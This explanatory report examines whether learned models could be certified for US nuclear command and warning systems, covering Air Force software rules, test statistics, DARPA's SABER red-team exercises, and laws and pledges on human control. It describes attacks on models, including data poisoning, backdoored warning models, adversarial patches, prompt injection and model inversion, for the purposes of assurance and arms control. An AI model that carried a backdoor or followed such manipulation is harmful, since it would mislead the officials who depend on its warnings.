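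The fourth standard used to require only "adequate security". An official quoted in the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* said that the old standards had "not substantively changed" since 1960. The new wording takes effect only as the armed services revise their own rules.

All four standards serve the "never" side of the always/never dilemma. Like the codes and locks on the weapons, they do not protect against an order based on a false warning. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for building the warheads, has its own surety programme. The department's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) also covers the "always" side, since it lists denial of authorised use among the dangers.

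### How the Air Force certifies software

The most detailed public rules are in the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended 2022). They apply to software that handles data used to target, authorise, arm or launch a nuclear weapon. Engineers must trace each "critical signal" from the person who gives a command to the part of the weapon that acts on it, and list every component that could alter it on the way.

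For the most sensitive software, a separate team checks that the program does what it should and nothing else. The team assumes somebody may have sabotaged the program and looks for evidence. It can't belong to the same company as the developers or share its test methods with them, and its members must wait at least three years before joining the development team. The tools that turn source code into a working program also need protection. One approved method is to buy them without letting the seller know what they are for.

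At the end, the team should rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result bit for bit with the delivered version. The table shows how a learned model would fare under some of the main rules.

| Air Force rule | Consequence for a learned model |
|---|---|
| Inspectors should be able to understand and audit all source code | The code that runs the model may be short and clear, but the model's behaviour depends on its parameters |
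| Developers may use commercial or open-source software only after fully reviewing its source code | A closed commercial model fails, and a model with public parameters still can't be reviewed like ordinary code |
| Software may not change its own instructions | A model that keeps learning in service would at least break the spirit of the rule |
| Only the certified version may go into use | Every retrained version needs certification |
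| Developers may not send frequent updates straight to users | The model can't adapt quickly to new conditions |

The Department of the Air Force counts external parameters and data files as software if they affect how a weapon system operates, so a developer would struggle to argue that a model's parameters are data and therefore exempt from the rules on code.

A frozen model would avoid some of these problems, since an inspector can easily check that a file of parameters hasn't changed. Rebuilding the model, as one would recompile a program, would be harder. It means training the model again from the same data, and small differences in the random starting point or the hardware can produce different parameters. A team could probably control these differences for a small image model, but could hardly do so for a large commercial language model, because it would not have the training data.

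The rule on flash memory shows how strict the standard is. Flash chips often move data so that no part wears out early. The Air Force forbids this wherever it could affect a critical signal, unless developers test every possible combination of addresses. Such a test is feasible for a memory chip but not for a model that takes images as input, because even a 100-by-100-pixel grayscale image with 256 levels of brightness has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible versions.

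Programme managers can apply for exceptions, so the rules don't completely exclude a learned model. The rules also allow frequent updates to less critical software, as long as the critical software takes no input from it. A retrained model could therefore analyse status reports from a nuclear weapon system, but it could not send anything back.

### What the weapon rules leave out

The list of functions in the Air Force rules does not include attack warning. The Department of Defense refers to a separate, classified directive for the safety and security of nuclear command and control, so outsiders can't tell whether warning software has to pass equally strict checks.

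The rules also exempt the software that plans aircraft missions from certification. The Department of the Air Force reasons that a person shows intent by entering the target data into the weapon system. This is sensible if the person can judge the plan, but if a model drafted it and the operator only copies it across, the exemption relies on the kind of human review that failed at Minab.

A rule for weapon navigation would be worth copying for warning systems. When a weapon finds its position with two independent instruments that use different physical effects, such as an inertial system and a radar, each instrument may be exempt from the full check. But the software that combines their readings will probably need the strictest check, because an error there affects the final position regardless of which instrument was right. The same reasoning applies to a model that merges satellite and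 radar warnings.

### How many tests would be enough?

Certification of a learned model would have to rely heavily on testing. Suppose that a model fails in a fraction *p* of trials and that the trials are independent. The chance that it passes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, a tester can set this chance at 5 per cent:

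(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

A real record from nuclear command shows how little a few years without failure can prove. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) quotes General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, who told Congress in 2019 that he had not once lost contact with the nuclear forces in 27 months. (Hayes directs the Nautilus Institute and is not the Hays cited earlier.) If each of those roughly 820 days counts as one trial, the record shows only that the daily failure rate was below about 0.4 per cent, or one day in 270.

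Even with a false-alarm rate of one in a million a day, about half of a single sensor's alarms would be false in the first section's invented example, where a real attack came on one day in a million. The three million failure-free trials needed to test for that rate would take about 8,200 years at one verdict a day. A single failure would raise the total needed to about 4.7 million.

Testers could try to speed this up by recording a verdict every second, which would produce three million in 35 days. But a sensor records nearly the same scene from one second to the next, so these verdicts are far from independent. Simulation has a similar problem. If a simulator makes 3,000 variations on each of 1,000 scenarios, and the model tends to pass or fail all the variations on a scenario together, the three million tests provide only about as much evidence as 1,000 independent tests. They rule out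 only failure rates above 0.3 per cent.

A second sensor could reduce the testing needed if its errors were independent of the first sensor's. Then 3,000 clean trials of each would be enough to support a joint false-alarm rate of one in a million. But separate trials can't show that the errors are independent, and establishing the joint rate directly would again take about three million trials of both sensors together.

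These bounds, like any average, don't hold once an opponent picks the inputs. A model that fails on one input in ten million has a 74 per cent chance of passing three million random trials, so testers also have to search deliberately for failures, as an attacker would. An unsuccessful search gives no numerical bound, unlike a clean series of random trials, because a better attacker might have found a failure.

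Retraining also restarts the count of trials. The new version may behave like the old one on most inputs, but trials of the old version don't prove that it does. An air force that retrained a model every month would need three million new trials each time to keep the same assurance.

### Learning from attacks that never happened

*Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture* (Falcone, 2019), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, makes a hopeful comparison with radiology. A model can learn to detect cancer from scans of patients whose diagnoses are known, and it misses fewer cancers as it trains on more cases. Falcone suggests that similar methods could help identify false alarms in nuclear warning.

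The comparison works better for false alarms than for attacks. Warning sensors record clouds, fires, satellite launches and test missiles all the time, so developers have many examples of events that are not attacks. They might also have enough ordinary launches to show that a model misses fewer than one in 100, which takes about 300 trials without a miss. But nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack. Test missiles usually fly singly or in small numbers, from known sites and in peacetime, and may look quite different from hundreds of missiles launched together while someone jams the sensors.

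Simulation can fill the gap only with the kinds of attack its designers expect. If developers use the same simulator for training and testing, the model may also score well by learning that simulator's quirks. Testing on a second simulator, built by a separate team, would make this easier to detect, though both teams might share a wrong idea of the enemy's plans.

Simulated attacks used to train warning models could also be mistaken for real ones. A training programme would produce far more simulated launch data than the 1979 training tape held, and might run it through the same software as live sensor data, so engineers would need to keep the two strictly apart.

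### Are the Pentagon's testers ready?

The US Air Force, which runs many nuclear command systems, asked for outside advice on how to test AI. The resulting National Academies report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing or acquiring AI, and that the Pentagon had not yet published formal department-wide guidance. Individual projects had made up their own methods, and nobody below the secretary and the service chiefs had enough authority to change this.

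The committee's main recommendation was to put a general or a senior civilian in charge of AI testing. It also wanted a permanent red team, more training for testers and far more investment in data. It noted that research on attacks relied on public datasets that did not resemble operational data, and that nobody understood well how an attack would affect people and AI working together.

The National Academies also argued that testing must continue after a model enters service. Even a routine update to a sensor's software can alter the data enough to make a model less accurate. The committee therefore favoured frequent updates with constant testing, as commercial software companies do.

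This conflicts with the Air Force's nuclear rules, which forbid such updates for critical software because they would bypass the independent team. Both positions are reasonable, because a model becomes less accurate without updates, but frequent updates leave too little time to fully inspect any version. A workable compromise might be to retrain and test new versions outside the live system and certify one every few years. The Air Force already allows developers to deliver unfinished versions during development. Between certifications, however, the live model would become less accurate, and an opponent would have years to study it.

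Progress in testing AI against attack was slow after 2023. In March 2025 a DARPA programme manager told companies that the Pentagon had no proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams and no place for them to practise. Its cyber red teams followed established procedures that had no equivalent for attacks on AI.

### DARPA's field tests

DARPA started the SABER programme to fill this gap. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers had mostly tested attacks in simulations or controlled physical settings, so the risks to battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". The agency wants to build a red team that serves as a model for others. The team would attack real military systems in the field and develop methods that others can reuse.

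In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the programme manager, Bastian (2025), planned two nine-month exercises. The red team attacks at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A ground vehicle that drives itself across country | A drone that can finish its mission without human control |
| Main sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, satellite navigation, lidar and radar | Cameras, possibly with thermal imaging |
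| Normal measure of success | Average speed | Share of missions completed |
| Red team's aim | Slow the vehicle down | Make missions fail |

The team can combine printed patches, poisoned data, hacking and jamming, and can tamper with the surroundings, the sensors, the stored data or the model itself. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the exercises will compare attackers who know the system fully with others who know little or nothing about it, and the team will have to consider several sensors at once. Exercises with the ground vehicle could therefore test combined sensors under attack, which the RAND study did not do.

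Bastian scores the red team with a formula:

R = 1/(θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

- P is the target's performance under attack divided by its normal performance.
- T is the time the team needs to produce the attack, on a standard scale.
- C is the cost, also on a standard scale.
- The three θs are weights that add up to 1.

A higher R means a more effective red team. The first experiment sets a baseline, and the targets for the next three are 10, 20 and 40 per cent above it.

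Say that performance has a weight of 0.5 and that time and cost have 0.25 each. In the first experiment, the vehicle keeps 80 per cent of its normal speed, and T and C are both 0.6. Then

R = 1/(0.4 + 0.15 + 0.15), or about 1.43.

A 40 per cent improvement would bring R to 2. The team could achieve this by slowing the vehicle to 40 per cent of its normal speed with time and cost unchanged. It could also slow the vehicle only to 80 per cent and reduce T and C to 0.2. Both attacks would get the same score, although the first does three times as much damage. Readers therefore need P, T and C separately to judge how dangerous the attacks are.

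In February 2026 DARPA awarded contracts of $3.9 million to BAE Systems and $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin, as reported in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The headline is misleading, since DARPA says SABER is meant to find weaknesses, not develop defences. If the planned two years of work began with these contracts, it would finish in early 2028. The exercises require a Secret clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication, so outsiders may learn little about the results.

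SABER will provide only indirect evidence about nuclear command. It tests vehicles and drones that use small models to classify what their sensors detect. A missile warning model might be of the same general type, but its sensors and surroundings would be very different. The programme excludes language models, as well as ordinary cyber attacks and jamming that disable a system without affecting its AI. It therefore won't show whether a real enemy would find those attacks easier than attacking the AI, as RAND's researchers suspected.

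### Old equipment and secret results

A certified model would still have to work with the rest of the command system. Hays notes that parts of that system are only now becoming digital, and Hayes cites a description of the network as a patchwork with no common operating system or programming language. Engineers would have to convert data from each old system into a form the model could use. When they later replaced that equipment, the data might change and the model might need retraining.

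The network's age also makes its present reliability hard to interpret. Hyten praised the system but admitted in the same testimony, "I really can't effectively explain that to you." The network grew over 50 years through different paths and structures. Replacing one part with a learned model could remove a protection that nobody recorded.

STRATCOM measures how well the network performs. A 2020 instruction, which Hayes obtained through a freedom of information request, requires the services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry it out in time. STRATCOM also grades the radio links between command aircraft and missile silos. A link that works 99 per cent of the time is graded green, and one that works less than 96 per cent of the time is graded red. About 300 tests without a failure would support a claim of 99 per cent, far fewer than would be needed to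 establish a failure rate of one in a million.

The instruction has no measures for AI. Hayes proposes adding a model's error rates, its resistance to adversarial inputs and the time people need to work with it, though he accepts that STRATCOM may have updated its methods since 2020. He also repeats a 1987 warning from Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, that nuclear war would destroy relay stations, disturb radio waves and force crews to improvise, so peacetime tests are a poor guide to how the network would perform. A model trained on peacetime traffic would face the same sudden change in conditions.

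Outsiders can't check most of this. STRATCOM blacked out the numerical thresholds for many of its tests and withheld some unclassified passages because together they might reveal secrets. A model trained on classified data is also hard to share, since an attacker who can query it may be able to reconstruct parts of that data. The National Academies call this a model inversion attack.

Secrecy added only a little protection in RAND's small experiment. Public scrutiny, by contrast, exposed the weak prompt-injection defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. An independent team with security clearances could do similar work in private, but it would be much smaller than the research community that tests public models. For a nuclear warning model, a government could publish the general design and test methods while keeping the parameters and sensor data secret.

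### Models from commercial suppliers

The armed forces could train a small sensor model themselves, but they would probably have to buy a leading language model from one of a few companies. This makes the usual precautions hard to apply. A government can buy a compiler without revealing what it is for, but it would be hard to hide the purpose of a large classified contract for a language model. The company also chose the training data and may treat the details as a trade secret.

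The surety policy makes several offices responsible for supply chains. The Defense Intelligence Agency assesses threats from suppliers, and the National Security Agency looks for weaknesses in the software and hardware of nuclear weapon systems. These checks might uncover a hostile owner or a known flaw, but they can't rule out a backdoor in a large model.

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows that a model's supplier can become a problem. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company requested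 a rehearing in October.

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

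The case was not about nuclear command, and the ruling does not show that anyone had tampered with a model. But the majority's concern could apply to any company that can change a model after selling it. The Air Force's nuclear rules already address part of this concern, because they would not let a supplier send updates straight to critical software. The government could also keep its own frozen copy of the model on computers that the supplier can't reach. The government would still depend on the supplier's original training, and on its help when the model needed replacing.

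Political disputes can also end a contract much faster than engineers can certify a substitute. If a command built its procedures around one company's model and then had to remove it, the command would have to test the replacement, and its officers would have to learn how the new model fails. Keeping a second supplier's model certified would reduce this risk but roughly double the testing. A precaution that requires less testing is to give commercial models only tasks the command can still do without them.

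## Which laws and international commitments limit AI in nuclear command?

The surety rules cover nuclear weapons and the software that controls them. The other limits on AI in nuclear command come from American statutes and policy documents, and from promises between governments. Nearly all the promises concern who decides to use a nuclear weapon. Rules that protect a model from tampering appear mostly in American security and procurement law.

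### American law and policy

The best-known American commitment, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, is to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment beyond the launch order to the warnings and briefings that come before it. But the review doesn't define which actions are critical, and an officer who passes on a corrupted warning in good faith satisfies the rule. The commitment is also policy rather than law, so the review of nuclear forces that officials began in 2026 could change it.

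In October 2024 the Biden administration repeated the rule in a framework for national security agencies, which prohibited using AI to remove that human. Such a framework binds only the executive branch. A new presidential memorandum on AI in national security followed in 2026, so the 2024 wording may no longer apply.

In section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The section mentions the functioning of weapon systems, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the need for a human to act when the armed forces carry out a president's decision. An enemy who fooled software that authenticates launch orders would therefore be attacking something the section protects. The section does not mention missile warning or intelligence, and the human action it requires comes after the president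 has decided. Statements of policy also rarely create enforceable duties.

The act for fiscal 2026 deals with manipulation much more directly. Section 1512 required the Pentagon to adopt a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days, covering threats such as model tampering, prompt injection, model extraction and attacks through suppliers. Section 1513 calls for security standards for companies that provide AI to the department, and lists data poisoning among the risks. The department-wide policy presumably applies to nuclear command, although Congress did not write either section specifically for it. Both sections leave the Pentagon to judge how much protection is enough. A supplier required to search a model for backdoors may still miss them. Congress passes a new authorization act every year, so it could tighten or loosen these requirements in the act for fiscal 2027.

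The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, binds the armed forces and the department's civilian offices. The 2023 version requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Its testing rules assume an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, so they are closer to adversarial testing than anything in the nuclear pledges. However, the directive covers only weapon systems. A model that detects launches or summarises intelligence is not a weapon, so a false warning from such a model could reach the president without the directive applying.

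### Promises between governments

In a 2022 working paper submitted to the United Nations, Britain, France and the United States jointly promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The wording is almost the same as in the American review. Shanahan notes that the paper doesn't mention AI, and that the State Department included this commitment in the first draft of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of principles for other governments to endorse. The final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

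Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower statement when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time China had publicly agreed to this with the United States. Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks that it was a valuable first step, though they described overall progress since 2024 as modest. The statement doesn't include "informing", so it covers only the last step. It is also not binding, and the leaders set up no procedure for checking compliance.

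India joined the list in October 2026, when its delegate told a UN committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", as reported in News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). He added that AI in nuclear command raised "real questions". Like the Lima statement, India's statement covers the decision but not the information behind it.

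Governments have also discussed the subject at a series of summits on responsible military AI, which have spread the language of human control to states without nuclear weapons. The 2024 summit in Seoul produced a non-binding "blueprint for action" that repeated the British, French and American wording on nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, China and the United States, the two countries that matter most for military AI, both declined to sign the final declaration. The series continues in Nairobi in April 2027, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

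### The United Nations

The first UN resolution specifically about AI in nuclear command passed on 1 December 2025. The text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is usually known as resolution 80/23. It has four operative paragraphs:

1. It demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that contain AI.
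2. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that affirm this and put it into practice, and to rule out systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. It also invites them to tell relevant forums how they do it, as far as national security allows.
3. It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
4. It puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

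The first paragraph is broader than the Lima statement because it covers the whole command system, not only the decision to launch. The Assembly mentions manipulation only in the preamble, which gives reasons for the resolution but makes no requests. It expresses concern there that "malfunction, exploitation or intrusion" could lead an AI system to produce misleading outputs, which could lead to the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Assembly does not ask states in any operative paragraph to protect their training data, test their models against attack, or leave other states' models alone.

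The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted for it, although four had already made much the same commitment.

Their explanations differed. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to take up the issue before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. France, Britain and the United States said the text left out the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan complained that the resolution omitted risks beyond command systems and didn't account for differences in how nuclear states run those systems and how much they disclose about them. None of these reasons is an objection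 to human control itself. Mennesson and Harjani argue that the opponents wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about how they should behave. That seems likely, since a General Assembly resolution can't oblige them to do anything.

A broader resolution on military AI passed in the same session by 167 votes to 5, with Russia and the United States among those opposed. The United States had supported a similar text a year before (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*), but its delegation now said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. The resolution led to an informal exchange of views in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026, which Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes as the first meeting of its kind under UN auspices. By October,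 the United States was telling the Assembly's disarmament committee that the UN was the wrong place to debate superintelligence in the military domain.

Treaties have added few limits on AI in nuclear command. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which almost every state has joined, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits them to disarmament talks. Its 2026 review conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so it produced no new agreed commitments for those five states, including on AI.

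At the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, members warned on 4 December 2026 about AI in nuclear command and early warning and called on nuclear states to ensure human control (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations*, 2026). The treaty binds the 75 countries that have ratified it, none of which has nuclear weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

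### Is a promise of human control enough?

The table compares these commitments by their legal force and by how they treat an attack on a model.

| Commitment | Whom it binds | Does it address manipulation of a model? |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | US executive branch, while the policy lasts | No, but it requires human involvement in informing the president |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | US government, as a statement of policy | In part: it protects the validation of orders |
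| Sections 1512 and 1513, fiscal 2026 | The Pentagon and its AI suppliers | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | In part: it requires tests against countermeasures, for weapons only |
| British, French and US working paper | Three governments, politically | No, but it covers informing as well as executing |
| Biden–Xi statement | Two governments, politically | No |
| Resolution 80/23 | Nobody, legally | Only in the preamble |

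Critics of human-control pledges argue that a government could keep all of them and still start a war because of a manipulated model. If a backdoored warning model produced a false warning of an attack, and the officers, the president and the missile crews all believed it, people would still have taken every consequential step, as the pledges require.

Shanahan, an insider, calls the consensus on launch decisions encouraging but says it overshadows the harder problem of false confidence in the information that reaches leaders. Mennesson and Harjani describe a poisoned model that ignores certain threats, and warn that nobody may notice until a crisis. Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto told a forum before the prohibition treaty's conference that leaders who use AI must interpret an opponent's intentions and also track how their own systems behave. In *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense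 Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, Karim (2026) reports Fausto's point that these systems' outputs depend heavily on data quality.

The wording with "informing" partly answers this criticism because it keeps people involved before information reaches the president. It would rule out a system that sends a model's alert straight to the president's screen. But the experiments on human review suggest that people often can't tell a manipulated output from a sound one, especially without separate evidence. A pledge to require independent evidence as well as human involvement would protect much more, but no government has made one.

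The usual reply is that rivals will make only simple promises, and recent diplomacy supports this. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva failed to agree on binding rules even for ordinary autonomous weapons. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted such rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, and the forum works by consensus. The states gave themselves two more years to draft rules that may be optional. Missile-warning software is far more secret, so a proposal to regulate its training data would presumably do worse.

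A simple promise also has some value because every government can understand it and it excludes the most frightening design, a learned model with authority to launch. Shanahan considers automated launch authority one of the gravest risks but also one of the easiest to prohibit. A leader who has made the promise publicly would find it harder to approve such a system quietly, and military planners can cite the promise when someone proposes one.

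The critics are right about the content of the pledges, and the defenders are probably right about what was negotiable in 2024. These positions conflict only if a government treats its pledge as a reason to stop worrying about its models. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements have to turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. The United States can adopt some safeguards without an agreement, such as keeping an unfiltered sensor feed or training its officers to doubt a screen, even if China doesn't do the same. It has good reason to, because its own president would be the one deceived. But it can't by itself secure a rival's restraint in attacking those models or a way to ask the rival about a suspicious event.

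### Why verification is hard

Arms control inspectors have mostly measured physical objects. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart with a radiation detector, because the two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads and so gave off different patterns of neutrons. Trained people on both sides could check such a reading against an objective standard.

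Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent for AI. Researchers are developing methods to explain how neural networks work internally in terms people can understand, but these don't yet yield evidence that all experts would accept. Without such evidence, an inspector who examined a model and a general who owned it could disagree indefinitely about what it would do.

Some parts of a pledge to keep humans in control would be easier to check than others. An inspector could watch officers turn keys during an exercise, but a programmer could remove the need for those officers with an update the following week, and satellites would not detect the change. It is even harder to establish whether the officers had a real choice, because that depends on their training and on the time and evidence available to them. In a crisis, all of these may differ from what the inspector saw.

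Checking a model for tampering would require even more access. Inspectors would want its parameters and training data, which a rival could use to prepare a white-box attack. No government would give a rival that advantage to prove that its warning system was sound.

A digital fingerprint of the model's file could avoid part of this problem, because inspectors can't reconstruct the model from it. But they would still not know whether the warning centre runs that file, or whether the file contained a backdoor from the beginning. A matching fingerprint can show that the model hasn't changed, which is useful only to someone who already trusts the model.

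Fujimoto and Benz add, following Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, that private companies lead AI development and that AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. They doubt the time is right for formal AI arms control and see more promise in confidence-building measures, which reduce risk by sharing information rather than imposing limits. The published policies that resolution 80/23 calls for are one such measure. Political conditions are poor, however. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

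Weak verification matters less when a state has its own reasons to keep a promise. No leader gains much from letting a machine start a nuclear war, so an unverified pledge to keep humans in control is still fairly believable. Russia may be a partial exception, because its planners worry about retaliating after their leaders are dead. A promise not to interfere with a rival's models is much less believable, because the advantages of cheating could be large and the rival might never find out.

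### Pledges not to interfere

Under a non-interference pledge, states would promise not to attack one another's nuclear command systems, including by poisoning data or tampering with models. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar promise in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, when they agreed not to interfere with the satellites and other sensors that each used to check the other's compliance. New START contained a similar clause, which lapsed with the treaty.

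That precedent is encouraging but only loosely comparable. A government can usually tell when someone has blinded or jammed its satellite, whereas a good backdoor gives no sign that it is there. The old clauses also protected sensors whose purpose both sides understood. Most American NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, so a pledge covering all of them would put much of the Pentagon's network off limits in a conventional war, which a rival would be unlikely to accept. A pledge limited to purely nuclear systems would be easier to accept but would leave out many of the satellites and intelligence models that influence nuclear decisions. To define precisely what a pledge covers, each side would have to tell the other which systems its deterrent depends on.

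Spying is a further difficulty because states break into each other's networks to gather information, and the first steps of an intrusion look the same whether the intruder means to copy files or alter them. No nuclear power is likely to give up spying on another's nuclear forces. A pledge could permit copying and forbid altering, but a state that found an intruder in its warning network would have to guess which the intruder meant to do.

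An opponent can attack a model without breaking into it, by publishing poisoned text on the open web or by varying its own missile tests so that a rival's model learns the wrong patterns. Armed forces have long used decoys and deception, and few would promise to stop. States drafting a pledge against interference would need to specify whether it covers these methods.

Some strategists instead favor sabotaging AI, or threatening to. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter a rival from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. Conti's proposal to secretly poison military models has a similar logic. If governments came to treat AI sabotage as a normal tool of deterrence, they would need a clear exception for warning and command systems. A state that discovered sabotage would also have to believe that the other side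 had respected that exception.

A narrow pledge still seems worth making. States could promise not to corrupt the sensors, models and links that serve missile warning and launch orders, even those that also have conventional uses. The pledge would not cover espionage. Its main effect would be inside each state, where a cyber commander who wanted to tamper with a rival's warning data would have to explain to political leaders why they should break the pledge. That might prevent the careless operations that worry Avin and Amadae, in which the attacker doesn't realise that the target supports nuclear forces. The pledge wouldn't stop a government determined to strike first, and leaders should not relax their own defences because of it.

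### Incident hotlines

Hotlines have a longer history and need less trust. Washington and Moscow set up a direct link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In a 1971 agreement with no expiry date, they also agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement predates data poisoning, but its wording would fit such an attack fairly well. It also shows that rivals will sometimes agree to more than general promises. However, it binds only the United States and Russia, not China.

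In 2013 the two governments added channels for computer security incidents, including a direct line between senior officials. An AI hotline could use these channels to carry messages about suspected tampering with a model if both sides agreed on what to report and trained their duty officers to understand the reports.

During an alarm, a call would help less than one might hope. Suppose that a president thinks there is an even chance that a warning is real and calls the other leader, who denies having launched anything. An innocent leader would always deny it. If an attacker would deny it nine times in ten, the chance that the attack is real falls only to

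(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1), or about 47 per cent.

The denial is almost no evidence of innocence, because an attacker would also deny it. The other side could provide stronger evidence by offering something that the president's officers can check with their own sensors, such as the position of bombers that the model reported as airborne. If an innocent government could always do this and an attacker could do it only one time in ten, the chance of an attack would fall to about 9 per cent. But such checks take time, and the president has only minutes.

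A hotline is more useful when the danger develops slowly. A government that finds tampering in an intelligence model could ask about it before the next crisis, and a government planning a test launch that will look unusual could give notice. A hostile government could exploit the caller's admission that its systems may be compromised, so the caller might ask about the intrusion without naming the affected model.

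A hotline works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Faked voices are a newer problem, and one reason to prefer authenticated text to a telephone call. The original hotline between Washington and Moscow used teleprinters so that both leaders could study a written message before replying.

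## What do advisers on this subject examine, and what do they recommend?

Boards of scientists, research centres and private institutes study possible uses of AI in nuclear command and advise officials on which to allow and how to check them. No public adviser appears to have tested a real nuclear warning model, so advisers mostly sort proposed uses by risk and suggest who should judge them.

### Who gives the advice?

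Some advisers belong to official bodies. The Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon (also officially called the Department of War) on technology from the 1950s until 29 January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its merger with the younger Defense Innovation Board. The department's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) describes the merger as a move away from "indecisive overlapping groups". The department later said the merged board had 33 appointments. The board's first tasks concern a missile test range in the Pacific and software delivery, not AI in nuclear command.

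JASON is an independent panel of scientists that conducts studies for defence and intelligence agencies. In 2017 it warned that AI researchers had not systematically addressed reliability, fragility or "attackability", according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2017). It also doubted that the usual ways of validating software would work on neural networks, and called this a potential roadblock to military use. A learned model would have trouble meeting the Air Force's nuclear software rules, which suggests that JASON was right.

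The Pentagon has been an unreliable customer of the JASON advisory panel. It cancelled JASON's contract in 2019 and would not explain why, according to FAS's *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*. Congress then told the Pentagon to keep consulting the panel. The Pentagon requested no money for this, according to FAS (2020), so the House of Representatives added $3 million. JASON has survived, and in March 2026 the Pentagon ordered a year of management support for it, worth up to $7.0 million, according to the contract database HigherGov.

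The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary body that Congress created. In 2021 it recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China.

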